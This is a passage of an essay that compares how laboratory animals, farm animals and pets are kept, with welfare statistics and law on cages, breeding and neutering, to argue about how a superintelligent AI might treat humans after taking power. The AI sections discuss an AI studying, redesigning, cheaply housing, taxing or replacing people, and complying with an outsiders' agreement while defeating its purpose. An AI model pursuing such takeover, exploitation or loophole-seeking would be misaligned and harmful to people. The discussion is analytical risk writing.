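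A common reason for keeping cages bare is the fear that mice with more to do will differ more from one another and blur the results. Cait and colleagues found no such increase in variation. They also cite cases in which testing in bare cages may have misled researchers. Flu vaccines that barely worked in conventionally housed mice worked much better in mice with better housing, and some experimental cancer drugs had milder side effects or none. According to *Using Mice to Model Human Disease*, a review of how housing stresses mice, researchers who think about housing at all mostly assume the guidelines are already optimal.

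So laboratories could give mice nests and wheels without harming their measurements, and might even improve them. Yet of the 71 studies in the meta-analysis that described their conventional cages, 57 provided no nest or shelter, and the share was no better among studies published since 2010. Law makes some difference, since Europe has required nesting material or shelter since 2010 and Canada has required it for mice since 2019, while the United States still does not. This gives reason to doubt that a keeper will grant whatever its purpose allows. Mice in bare cages lose a good deal because nesting material takes money and effort, and because nobody in charge has much reason to check whether the old cages were a mistake.

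### What ethics committees can change

In 1959, the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the main rules for limiting harm in animal research, now called the 3Rs. Researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures so that the remaining animals suffer less. EU law requires evaluators to apply these principles to every project and to approve only those whose expected benefits outweigh the expected harm to the animals.

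A committee reviewing a study of tumours in mice might ask whether the researchers could answer their question with cells in a dish, or with eight mice per group instead of twelve. It could insist that they kill each mouse when its tumour reaches a certain size instead of waiting for the disease to kill it. It could also require painkillers, unless the researchers showed that the drugs would distort the result. It cannot approve the study and also spare the mice the tumours, because the researchers want to study the tumours. If it finds that giving mice tumours is too harmful, it has to refuse the project.

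For the same reason, researchers can restrict even food and warmth. The European Commission lists scientific grounds on which countries have waived their ordinary standards of care, including studies that require a restricted diet, cold, noise, altered lighting or solitary housing.

European law forbids procedures likely to cause severe and lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, except under a special safeguard clause. No member state invoked any of the law's safeguard clauses in its first ten years. Most research falls far below this limit. Fewer than 9% of uses in the EU and Norway in 2023 were severe, down from nearly 11% in 2018. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that 81% of procedures were mild or below the threshold for mild, and the Home Office classed only 1% of experimental procedures as severe.

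Differences in the kinds of research, and in how laboratories judge severity, may account for some of the gap between 9% and 1%, but local habit matters too. One way to produce antibodies is to grow them in fluid that builds up inside a living mouse's abdomen, which causes severe suffering. Among the countries in the European Commission's figures, nearly all routine production by this method is in France. Other countries manage without it, so the pursuit of knowledge can hardly require it.

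Ethical review also pays little attention to housing and killing. Cait and colleagues point out that housing largely escapes review as long as cages meet the legal minimum, although by their results an ordinary cage causes enough distress to count as a moderately severe procedure under EU rules. The Home Office takes account of what an animal experiences as it dies but does not report deaths separately, so a painless death adds nothing to the recorded severity, however many months of life the animal loses.

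### Fewer tests, and the animals already held

Governments have recently pushed replacement harder than the other two principles. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out its animal testing requirements for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, said the same month that it would prioritize methods based on human biology. Britain followed in November 2025 with a strategy to end regulatory tests for skin and eye irritation on animals by the end of 2026 and to cut some drug studies on dogs and primates by 2030.

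Europe's experience suggests that replacing animals works where regulators accept an alternative. Animal uses for regulatory testing fell by 35% there between 2018 and 2023. Britain's latest figures look less encouraging, with procedures on dogs up 9% in 2025 and on primates up 15%, mostly for safety testing. But the British strategy came out only weeks before the end of that year, so the increases are weak evidence about whether it will work.

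A phase-out mainly helps animals that breeders would otherwise have produced. It gives no rights to a dog or monkey already in a laboratory. The laboratory may move the animal to another study, sell it, keep it, rehome it or kill it. In 2025, American laboratories held 45,510 primates that they were not using. Macaques can live for decades, so somebody has to pay for a long retirement or decide against one. Rise for Animals, an American campaign group, reports that one of the country's National Primate Research Centers has entered talks about becoming a sanctuary. If the talks succeed, its monkeys will survive because people found a new reason to keep them after the original one had gone.

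### Research without cages

Researchers can also learn a great deal about animals without confining them. The American figures for 2025 include 2,189 walruses, 515 Hawaiian monk seals and 5,355 cerulean warblers, all listed as used without pain, with none listed as being held but not used. Researchers studying wild birds typically catch, ring and release them, or just watch them. Caging warblers would ruin a study of where they migrate. EU law lets researchers work outside registered premises when the animals' home environment is essential to the science.

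Biologists value the warbler's behaviour in the wild, so they leave it with its mate and flock and let it die of natural causes. They also leave it exposed to parasites and predators, since protecting it would change what they came to observe. Belonging to a wild species does not in itself protect an animal. The same American list has 453 big brown bats in the column for pain not minimised.

Researchers can go further and let the subject decide, as they do with human volunteers. Before someone joins a drug trial, the researchers must explain the risks and obtain consent, and the volunteer may leave at any time without giving a reason. People do leave, and statisticians have developed ways to handle the missing data. Medicine has learned a great deal under these rules.

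However, improving the data was not why researchers adopted the rules on consent. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them the truth about their illness. It withheld penicillin after the drug had become the standard treatment, in order to observe the untreated disease. Although the researchers and the men were of the same species, the study ended only after a leak to the press caused a public outcry. Researchers can gain knowledge with their subjects' consent, but wanting knowledge does not make them ask for it. Today's volunteers are safer because courts, regulators and journalists can punish researchers who ignore volunteers' wishes.

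### Humans as an AI's research subjects

Musk and Schmidhuber hope that an AI would spare people because it found them interesting. The way laboratory animals live is one reason to doubt that this would be good for people. Another is that most researchers who keep mice are not especially interested in mice. They want to understand human disease, and mice are small, cheap and quick to breed. An AI might likewise keep people in order to learn about something else. In one version of the argument, it would study humanity to work out what kinds of aliens it might meet in space. That could be a reason to preserve some people, but not to give them long or pleasant lives, and the AI would probably learn much less from the thousandth human than from the first.

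In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be curious in the human sense. They agree that any capable mind has to investigate things it does not understand, but humans do so partly because it feels good. Another mind could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be. It could also allow for surprises, always checking a strange noise but digging up an odd patch of soil only when digging takes little effort. An AI that started out with a drive like curiosity might replace it with this kind of calculation, since the drive would waste effort on useless puzzles. They consider this the most likely outcome but don't claim it is certain.

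*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* answers the fascination argument mainly by saying, much as Mowshowitz did to Musk, that the same energy could go into something more interesting than people. An AI might build new minds to study, and for almost any set of tastes the most fascinating possible mind would not be human. If humans did happen to be the most fascinating thing possible, it says the outcome "would likely be horrible".

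This reply works well if the AI cares only about what is interesting and wants as much of it as possible. It is weaker if the AI has many aims, including a little curiosity. People could then be less interesting than other things and still be interesting enough to justify the tiny share of the AI's resources that Greenblatt thinks they would need. They might well be, because theirs is the only civilisation known to have arisen by natural evolution, and an AI could not make another original.

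Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with an interest in history might preserve people's brains, or store a description of their atoms in a file, and perhaps occasionally run a few of them as software under controlled conditions. Laboratories already do something similar with mice. When nobody needs a strain, laboratories often freeze its embryos or sperm and stop keeping the living colony, which saves money and loses nothing a future researcher would want.

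If an AI kept living people for study, how it treated them would depend heavily on what it was trying to learn. To find out how people respond to a drug, a famine or a new kind of government, it would want many similar groups, some left untreated for comparison, and a planned end to the experiment. It would have to leave people alone if it were studying how human societies develop by themselves, and they might not know they were being watched. Their lives would then be more like Truman's than a laboratory mouse's, except that nobody would write the script. People would be much better off in this second kind of study, though the AI might watch a plague and do nothing. We can't tell from the argument from curiosity which kind of study an AI would choose.

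Either kind of study would probably end. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only the tastiest cheesecake and spends a million years testing recipes before it settles on the best one and never experiments again. Schmidhuber expects AIs to stay fascinated with life while they do not fully understand it, which leaves open that they would lose interest once they do. Research on humans could end sooner if an AI found a substitute for its subjects. Animal advocates celebrate when a cell culture replaces a mouse, because breeders will produce fewer mice to suffer. But if an AI replaced people it kept only as a source of information with an accurate enough model of them, it would no longer have a reason to keep them alive.

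### Which freedoms research takes away

Laboratories consistently deny animals five of the nine freedoms. The animals cannot leave. Staff decide whether they mate and when to remove the young, because uncontrolled breeding would ruin a strain. The timetable of light, food and procedures leaves them little control over their day. Nearly all die early, with exceptions such as Britain's blood-giving horses and America's retired research chimpanzees. They also have no security if a study loses its funding or a breeder produces too many of them. Rich countries with strict laws also treat animals this way, so poverty cannot be the explanation.

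Few research animals choose their company. Most laboratory rodents live with others, but the keeper chooses the cagemates, and 32% of the studies in the housing meta-analysis kept each animal alone. People have altered the inherited form of nearly all laboratory mice and rats, though many of the fish, farm animals and wild species used in research come from stock that nobody redesigned for the laboratory. Physical damage ranges from a punched ear to the removal of an organ, depending on the study.

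Laboratories grant provision and care more dependably than any other freedom, because a sick or starving mouse usually spoils the data. They withdraw it when they want to measure sickness or hunger.

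## Animals kept for food

A farmer keeps chickens for their meat or eggs and has to sell at a price close to what other farmers charge. The farmer therefore values chickens for how much meat or how many eggs they produce for each euro spent on feed, housing and labour. Few farmers can afford expensive chickens, unlike laboratories, which can afford an expensive mouse if it gives a clean result.

According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 75 billion chickens, about 1.5 billion pigs and about 300 million cattle a year. Slaughterhouses kill roughly as many chickens in an hour as laboratories in the EU and Norway use animals in a year. About eight billion hens are laying eggs at any one time. Farmed fish may outnumber all of these, but nobody knows because most countries record them by weight.

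### A meat chicken and a laying hen

A broiler, or meat chicken, hatches in an incubator and never meets its mother. It lives on wood shavings or similar litter in a shed with perhaps tens of thousands of other chicks, which soon fill the space as they grow. European law lets farms that meet certain conditions keep up to 42 kilograms of chicken per square metre. At a typical slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms, that is 19 birds, each with less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper.

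Broilers now reach that weight in 34 or 35 days, according to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, a study of how much faster breeders could make them grow. Chickens can live for five to eight years, so a broiler killed at that age has lived less than 2% of its natural lifespan. Sparing broilers would not reliably give them the rest, because many that live past slaughter age soon go lame or die of heart failure.

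Some broiler chickens are lame before slaughter. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues published a survey of 51,000 British broilers at an average age of 40 days. About 28% walked badly, and 3% could hardly walk at all. Breeders have since put more effort into leg strength, so today's figures may be lower.

Laying hens come from different breeding lines than broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Male chicks from the laying lines can't lay eggs and put on meat too slowly to compete with broilers, so hatchery workers pick them out within about a day of hatching and kill them, usually with gas or in a high-speed grinder. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) puts the number killed in the EU at around 330 million a year.

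Many hatcheries then trim the females' beaks with an infrared beam, and the tip dies and falls off over the following weeks. Hens in large flocks pull out one another's feathers and sometimes peck each other to death, and a blunt beak does less damage. But a hen also uses her beak to explore and pick up food, and its tip is full of nerves. Sweden, Norway and Finland ban trimming, and farmers there limit pecking by providing better litter, managing the lighting carefully and choosing calmer strains.

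A laying hen starts laying at four or five months and lays about 300 eggs a year. Her wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lays perhaps a dozen a year and sits on them. American industry guidelines allow each hen in an ordinary cage 432 square centimetres, about two thirds of a sheet of A4. The EU banned such cages in 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which give each hen 750 square centimetres and include a nest, a perch and somewhere to scratch. When the hens' laying declines, at around eighteen months to two years old, the farmer sends them to slaughter and buys a younger flock.

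By the end of her laying life, a hen has probably broken a bone. Eggshell takes a lot of calcium, some of it from the hen's own skeleton, and modern hens begin to lay before the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, has fully hardened. Ida Thøfner and colleagues (2021) examined nearly 4,800 hens from forty Danish flocks at the end of their laying lives. Letting hens out of cages evidently doesn't solve the problem, since they found broken keels in 53 to 100% of the hens in flocks without cages, compared with 50 to 98% in flocks from enriched cages.

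### Sows and the control of mating

Many farmers keep a breeding sow in a stall too narrow for her to turn round, then move her to a similarly narrow farrowing crate to give birth and nurse. The crate saves space and makes it harder for her to lie on her piglets. EU law has limited stalls since 2013, but still permits confinement from a week before she gives birth until four weeks after her next insemination. This can add up to nearly half of a breeding cycle of about 21 weeks. In its 2021 reply to a petition against cages, the European Commission acknowledged that farmers regularly confine a large proportion of Europe's sows during this period. Pig farming continues in Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, which have largely done away with farrowing crates.

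In rich countries most sows and dairy cows conceive by artificial insemination. Workers collect semen from a male with valuable genes and use it to inseminate many females, most of which never meet him. This spreads the chosen genes faster than mating could and reduces disease. Commercial turkeys now depend on artificial insemination, because breeders have given the males such heavy breasts that they can't mate properly.

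### What breeding for yield leaves out

In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how far breeding had changed the broiler. The university keeps two flocks descended from the meat chickens of 1957 and 1978, which nobody has selectively bred since. The researchers raised 180 chicks from each flock and 180 from a 2005 commercial strain. All the birds got the same modern feed and the same kind of pen, so the differences between the groups must come almost entirely from their genes.

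| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kilogram of growth, first 42 days | Feed per kilogram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

The 2005 birds ended up 4.6 times as heavy as the 1957 birds. Six-week weight rose by about 3.3% a year, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase over 48 years. The feed savings are slightly overstated because the 1957 birds spilled more of their feed.

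The birds from 1957 stood upright with their necks extended, while the 2005 birds stood with their legs farther apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance the weight in front. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, a 2026 review, reports that the main breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern broiler's body at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a line kept without selective breeding since the 1950s.

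Zuidhof's group measured growth and meat, not health, but cited earlier research that linked this kind of breeding to skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and altered immunity. It can also strain the heart, because more muscle needs more oxygen and therefore more blood. In susceptible birds, the vessels of the lungs can't carry the extra flow, which overloads the right side of the heart. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, another 2026 review, describes this process but warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably leads to heart failure.

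Breeders can make chickens lame without intending to. Suppose a breeder weighs a thousand young birds and lets only the heaviest fifty reproduce. Some of the fifty are heavy because their bodies put nutrients into muscle that would otherwise have gone into bone, and their chicks inherit that tendency. Others carry a defect that would have killed them at six months. In the wild they would have left few descendants, but the defect persists on a farm that slaughters at five weeks because it makes no difference by that age. A breeder who measures only weight can cause both kinds of harm without noticing.

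Breeders can protect a trait only if they measure it, and even then they protect it only as far as its effect on profit justifies. Early poultry geneticists concentrated on weight, feed and meat yield partly because these were easy to measure and strongly inherited. Better statistics later let them select for sturdier birds as well, but a breeding company still has to decide how much a sound leg is worth. If faster growth earns the farmer five cents a bird and the resulting lameness loses two, a breeder who looks only at profit will accept the lameness.

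The parents of broilers suffer most from this arrangement. They carry the same genes for appetite and growth but have to live long enough to breed. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile. Farmers therefore feed them much less than that, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives.

### The efficiency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares use chickens to explain why an AI that kept humans for something they produced would probably not keep them well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry and, by an unlikely coincidence, regards human beings as a superb source of it. They expect it to do the following:

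1. Redesign the humans. The people now alive are not as symmetrical as people could be, so the AI would clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones.
2. House them as cheaply as possible. Storing people compactly takes fewer resources than letting them run around, and leaves more for making additional people.
3. Replace them when something better exists. The AI would stop keeping people once it could get its symmetry more efficiently from something else.

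Chickens support the prediction about redesign. Breeders have changed broilers so much that little further improvement may be possible. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that even a bird growing at the apparent biological maximum would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's broilers and use 8% less feed energy.

Chickens changed so quickly largely because they have many offspring. A hen can have about 120 chicks a year and a cock nearly a thousand, while a cow usually has one calf. Zuidhof attributes the smaller gains in cattle to this difference. Humans reproduce even more slowly, so an AI that relied on selective breeding would need centuries to produce a similar change. Gene editing or cloning could be much faster, and Yudkowsky and Soares have those methods in mind.

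The prediction about housing is right for most caged hens, but the cheapest system isn't always the most confining. European and American broilers mostly live on open floors, since cages tend to injure heavy birds and bruised meat sells for less. Cages for hens also save little. In a draft law that leaked in November 2026, the Commission estimates that ending cages and the killing of male chicks would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. About 0.1 cents of that is for the chicks, which leaves 0.2 cents for the cages, or 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. If the estimate averages the cost over all eggs, including the two thirds that already come from uncaged hens, the cost for each hen now in a cage is nearer €1.75 a year. Farmers keep millions of hens in cages to save sums of this size because a farmer who pays extra alone may lose customers to one who doesn't.

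Meat grown from cells has hardly begun to replace farmed chickens. Companies have sold small amounts of it since 2020, but people eat more farmed chicken than ever. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the delay to humans still being poor at rearranging atoms. An AI with more advanced technology might need much less time to replace the humans it kept.

Among chickens, though, one kind replaced another as a source of meat decades ago. When farmers kept the same kind for both eggs and meat, males were worth raising to eat. Specialised broilers took over meat production after the 1940s, and hatcheries have since killed the brothers of laying hens on their first day. These males were as healthy as before, but broilers produced more meat from the same feed.

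This argument, like the reply about fascination, is weaker if the AI has several aims, including some concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, but insist that such concern would have to be about people, and that a love of symmetry, truth or beauty would not lead to it.

### Whether self-interest makes a good keeper

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) assumes an equally selfish AI but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. His hypothetical AI gives no weight to human welfare but wants something humans make, such as zinc. People are too weak to punish it and have nowhere to flee. It can take all their zinc at once, which leaves them little reason to produce more, or it can take a share every year, like a tax, and leave them enough to keep working.

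Let *S* be what the AI gains in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people it has ruined, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing them. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

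δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI should tax as long as δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient enough, because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. He argues that even if it enslaved people, it would feed, treat and educate them whenever this increased what it could extract over the long run, and would have no reason for "gratuitous cruelty".

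In much of poultry farming, a farmer who cared only about money would want roughly what the birds want. Farmers vaccinate their flocks, keep young chicks warm and ventilate the sheds in summer. A broiler that dies at four weeks has eaten four weeks of feed and earned the farmer nothing, and an outbreak of disease can ruin a farm.

Crowding can increase a farmer's profit even when it harms the animals. Suppose a shed holds 20,000 broilers that reach 2.2 kilograms each, and adding 2,000 more lowers the average to 2.1 kilograms. Every bird is worse off, but the shed now produces 46,200 kilograms of chicken instead of 44,000. If the extra meat more than pays for the extra chicks and feed, the farmer gains by crowding them. Some injuries and illnesses also don't reduce yield, because they come too late or don't affect what the animal produces. A hen with a broken keel can go on laying, and a weak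 heart matters little to the yield from a bird that is slaughtered at five weeks.

A keeper's patience does not by itself protect individuals. Poultry breeding companies plan many generations ahead and guard their best lines, yet the broilers they supply live for five weeks. A patient keeper has good reason to protect future production, but an individual is safe only while keeping it is more profitable than replacing it. Thompson's formula describes the output of humanity as a whole, so it could hold even if the AI killed each person at fifty.

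Unlike hens, which cannot withhold their eggs, people can refuse to work. In another version of Thompson's model, the AI has only one chance to take from people, and they produce only enough to live on until it pays them in advance. This tactic could work if the AI needed their willing effort and had no easy alternative, but the model does not let the AI breed more obedient people or build machines to do the job.

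Thompson does explain why the AI might leave such work to people even if it could do the work better. Its computing power might be more valuable for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering, than for producing zinc. This principle, comparative advantage, gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have the means to live, but less reason to leave them their land and energy if purpose-built machines could produce more zinc with the same resources.

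### What outsiders' concern achieves

Some of the improvements in chickens' lives have come from pressure by voters and shoppers who neither own chickens nor profit from them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such pressure works, but add that somebody with some power has to care about the chickens themselves. Greenblatt's hypothetical aliens, who might trade with an AI to keep humans alive, would be in a similar position to the voters and shoppers.

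Compassion in World Farming has campaigned since 2018 to ban cages for farmed animals in Europe, and nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed its petition. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline, and the petition's organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timetable.

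The ruling does not order the Commission to ban anything. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the duty to keep the timetable up to date lasts only while the Commission intends to act. The institute worries that, having lost a case over a date it gave, the Commission will avoid giving dates to future petitioners.

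A proposal may still be close. In a July 2026 strategy, the Commission said it would propose new rules for hens and broilers by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027. *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026), by the Danish outlet Økologisk Nu, notes that the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits, although the petition covered them. The Commission's work programme for 2027 then did not mention the new standards. This is most worrying for pigs, because the proposal for them is due that year.

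The leaked draft covers hens and male chicks, and FarmingUK expects the Commission to present it on 9 December 2026. New or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing farms would have twelve years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040. The European Parliament and national governments would also have to approve the draft, and could change it.

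About 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025, down from around 180 million in 2021. National laws and retailers' policies therefore achieved a good deal while the Commission delayed. Austria and Luxembourg have banned enriched cages, and France has banned them on new and refurbished farms. The Commission estimates that its draft would raise shop egg prices by about 0.53%. Such a small increase makes it hard to excuse a 22-year wait from the start of the campaign, which would span about fifteen generations of laying hens.

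California moved faster by regulating what shops may sell. Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in close confinement, even if the animals lived in another state. The law treats confinement as cruel if it stops an animal from lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs or turning round freely. Brambell's committee had asked for similar freedoms in 1965. Pacific Research Institute's *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12* describes the requirements, which include cage-free housing for hens and at least 24 square feet (about 2.2 square metres) for each breeding pig. The requirements have applied in full since January 2024.

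More than 7.5 million Californians, 63% of those voting, voted for Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Many of them had presumably been buying the cheaper pork. A reader commenting on *Save our pigs*, from Coefficient Giving's newsletter about farm animals, gave a possible explanation, which is that a shopper who pays extra alone changes almost nothing and can leave the expense to others, while a law makes everyone pay. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that prices for the pork cuts the law covers rose about 20% in California in the first months, though some of that may reflect a temporary shortage of pork that met the rules.

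The industry challenged the law in the Supreme Court, which narrowly upheld it in 2023. Opponents then turned to Congress. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from imposing such rules on meat from other states. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill containing the act by 224 votes to 200 (Amundson and Block, 2026). An attempt to include it in the Senate agriculture committee's bill failed by one vote, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language*. Humane World for Animals has since announced the act's defeat (*Major victory*).

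Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, reports that in July 2026 a court dismissed most, but not all, of a pork company's claims against Proposition 12. The federal government is also suing California over its egg rules, and Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports that a judge has refused to dismiss the case. Eight years after Californians voted for Proposition 12, the animals' extra space still depends on judges and on close votes in Congress.

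More than 200 farmers from 30 states went to Washington in October 2025 to defend the law and a similar one in Massachusetts, according to Farm Action. Some had paid for roomier barns and wanted to keep the customers who would pay for the pork. One of them, Brent Hershey, told Sentient that the dispute was "absolute civil war in the pig industry". So outside pressure can give some keepers a financial interest in better treatment, and that interest may outlast the public's attention.

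During the 2010s campaigners persuaded hundreds of food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, even where the law didn't require it. McDonald's completed the change in its American restaurants in early 2024, ahead of schedule, while the supermarket chain Kroger replaced its 2025 pledge with a weaker target for 2030. Fewer than one in ten American hens lived outside cages in 2015, and more than four in ten did by 2025. State laws account for some of that increase, so it doesn't show exactly how much the pledges achieved.

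The campaign against killing day-old male chicks has led to machines that determine an embryo's sex inside the egg, so hatcheries can discard male eggs before they hatch. Germany and France already restrict the killing of hatched males, and the leaked EU draft would end it as a routine practice after five years, or ten for hatcheries that export chicks outside the EU. The Commission estimates the cost at 0.1 cents an egg, which is low because nobody has to raise the males. Discarding the eggs is a real improvement if early embryos feel nothing, as researchers generally believe, but it doesn't let any of the males grow up.

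An AI could keep an agreement that a third party made on humans' behalf and still defeat its purpose. If aliens paid it to stop killing people, it could comply by preventing births. If they paid for a certain amount of living space, it could provide the space and keep redesigning the people in it, much as cage-free hens have more room but still suffer broken breastbones. Outsiders also tend to win the changes that require the least sacrifice from the keeper. Broiler chickens that took eight weeks to reach slaughter weight would need 27% more feed energy than today's birds, and few countries have moved most of their production to them. No large farming country has seriously considered letting hens live out their lives after they stop laying.

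Greenblatt's estimates suggest that people might fare better than farmed animals on this point, since keeping everyone alive would use a tiny share of a powerful AI's resources. But farmers give way to outsiders because the outsiders can pass laws or shop elsewhere, and aliens would need something comparable to offer the AI or threaten it with.

### Which freedoms farming takes away

Farmers consistently kill animals before they have lived a full lifespan. European organic rules require chickens of fast-growing strains to live only 81 days, which is more than twice as long as an ordinary broiler lives. Farmers also slaughter organic hens when their laying declines, even on farms that charge high prices in rich countries. The animals have no security either, because a fall in yield or in the price of meat is enough reason for farmers to kill them.

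An unaltered inherited form is just as rare, even on pasture, where most animals belong to breeds that people developed for milk, meat or wool. The animals also cannot leave. Control over the day and choice of companions vary too much between farms to count as reliably sacrificed. Cattle on a large ranch, for example, may walk for miles and decide when to graze and rest, while a caged hen cannot. Some animals also keep their bodies intact. Beak trimming, tail docking and castration are common, but several countries have restricted one or more of them without giving up the food these animals provide.

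Nearly all farmers decide which animals breed. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that even farmers on friendlier terms with their cattle don't let them mate freely, because that would endanger future profits. What a farmer sells also determines whether a mother may raise her young. A beef cow usually nurses her calf for months, because the calf is the product and her milk makes it grow. A dairy farmer usually takes the calf away within a day or so, because the calf would drink milk the farmer could sell.

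## Animals kept for company

A pet owner values a bond with a particular animal, and the bond has to be pleasant for the owner. It is usually pleasant for the animal too, but an owner can enjoy a dog's company for years while the dog struggles to breathe or spends most of the day waiting by the door.

### What affection buys

Europeans keep about 70 million dogs and Americans about 90 million, according to *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?* (Arroube and Pereira, 2025). The paper cites a survey in which 97% of American pet owners considered their pets part of the family. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024.

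Much of that money goes on food and veterinary care, which *Major medical causes by breed and life stage for dogs* notes have lengthened dogs' lives. Pets are also among the few kept animals whose keepers intend them to grow old. *Yorkshire Terriers under primary veterinary care in the UK* groups them with humans in this respect, since owners generally expect a pet to die naturally or be put down by a vet when it is suffering. Half of British dogs live past 12.5 years, according to *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024).

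Many owners grieve for a dead pet as they would for a person, though people rarely mourn a broiler chicken this way. The psychologist Philip Hyland reported in 2026 that about 7.5% of the British adults in his survey who had lost a pet had symptoms that would count as prolonged grief disorder if a human had died.

Dogs seem to enjoy the bond too. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal attachment, in dogs and owners before and after half an hour together. Oxytocin rose in both when the dog gazed at its owner for a long time. Hand-raised wolves showed no such effect.

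### Neutering

Neutering usually means castrating a male or removing a female's ovaries, often along with her womb. *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water* reports that few people in the early twentieth century had heard of neutering dogs. It became common in the United States after 1971, when the first subsidised clinic opened amid public concern about strays. Six months became the standard American age for the operation, according to Hart and Hart (2021) in *An Ancient Practice but a New Paradigm*, but other countries have taken very different views.

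| Country | Dogs neutered | Attitude to neutering healthy dogs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | Vets encourage it, and about 32 states require it for pets adopted from shelters |
| United Kingdom | 54% | Vets' 2006 policy supports it for females and advises case-by-case decisions for males |
| Ireland | 47% | Welfare organisations encourage it |
| Sri Lanka | 27% | Most owners decline it |
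| Sweden | Under 10% | Legal since 1988, but vets reject it as a routine |

The British figure comes from a survey of only 431 owners. *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* used veterinary records of 2.2 million dogs and put the neutered share at 44%, but many of those dogs were still young. Among dogs over ten, 66% of females and 59% of males were neutered. The Sri Lankan figure comes from a door-to-door rabies campaign described in *Development of a high number, high coverage dog rabies vaccination programme*. When the vaccinators asked owners about neutering, 69% did not want it, most often because they thought it unnecessary. Cats are neutered more often than dogs, and *Neutering of cats and dogs in Ireland* cites a figure of 82% for cats in the United States.

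The usual public argument for neutering is that it prevents unwanted litters, but owners also hope it will make the animal easier to live with. Arroube and Pereira cite a survey in which 58% of Dutch owners of neutered dogs gave unwanted behaviour as a reason, most often aggression. One early study found that castration reduced roaming in 90% of males. More recent studies tend to find that neutered dogs are more fearful and anxious, and some find them more aggressive. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because owners are more likely to neuter a dog that already misbehaves.

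Norwegians keep dogs without routinely neutering them. Their Animal Welfare Act, in the Norwegian Government's translation, allows castration only when it is necessary for animal welfare or for "other specific reasons". Farstad explains in *Canine neutering* that this generally rules it out for healthy dogs, with exceptions for guide dogs and some dogs with serious behaviour problems. An official told Science Norway that the country nevertheless has no stray dogs. Owners prevent litters with leads and fences. The law is more lenient about neutering cats, because cats roam. A Norwegian pet therefore usually stays intact or roams freely, but not both, and it rarely raises young.

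### Benefits and harms to health

*Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020) compared neutered and intact dogs using a Californian veterinary hospital's records, which covered fifteen years for most breeds. The study counted cases of four kinds of cancer and three joint disorders, including hip dysplasia, in which the hip develops badly. In most breeds the age of neutering made no clear difference, but in several larger breeds, dogs neutered before six months had far more joint disease.

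| Dogs | At least one joint disorder if intact | If neutered before six months |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, male | 5% | 25% |
| Golden retriever, female | 4% | 18% |
| German shepherd, male | 6% | 19% |
| German shepherd, female | 5% | 20% |
| Australian cattle dog, female | 2% | 15% |

A likely reason is that sex hormones help stop bone growth, so a dog without them grows for longer and its joints may fit less well. But Great Danes showed no increase, and neither did Chihuahuas or other small breeds. Cancer followed a different pattern, rising among female golden retrievers from 5% in intact dogs to between 11 and 17% in neutered ones, depending on their age at the operation. Among male boxers it rose from 17% to 32% in those neutered before the age of two.

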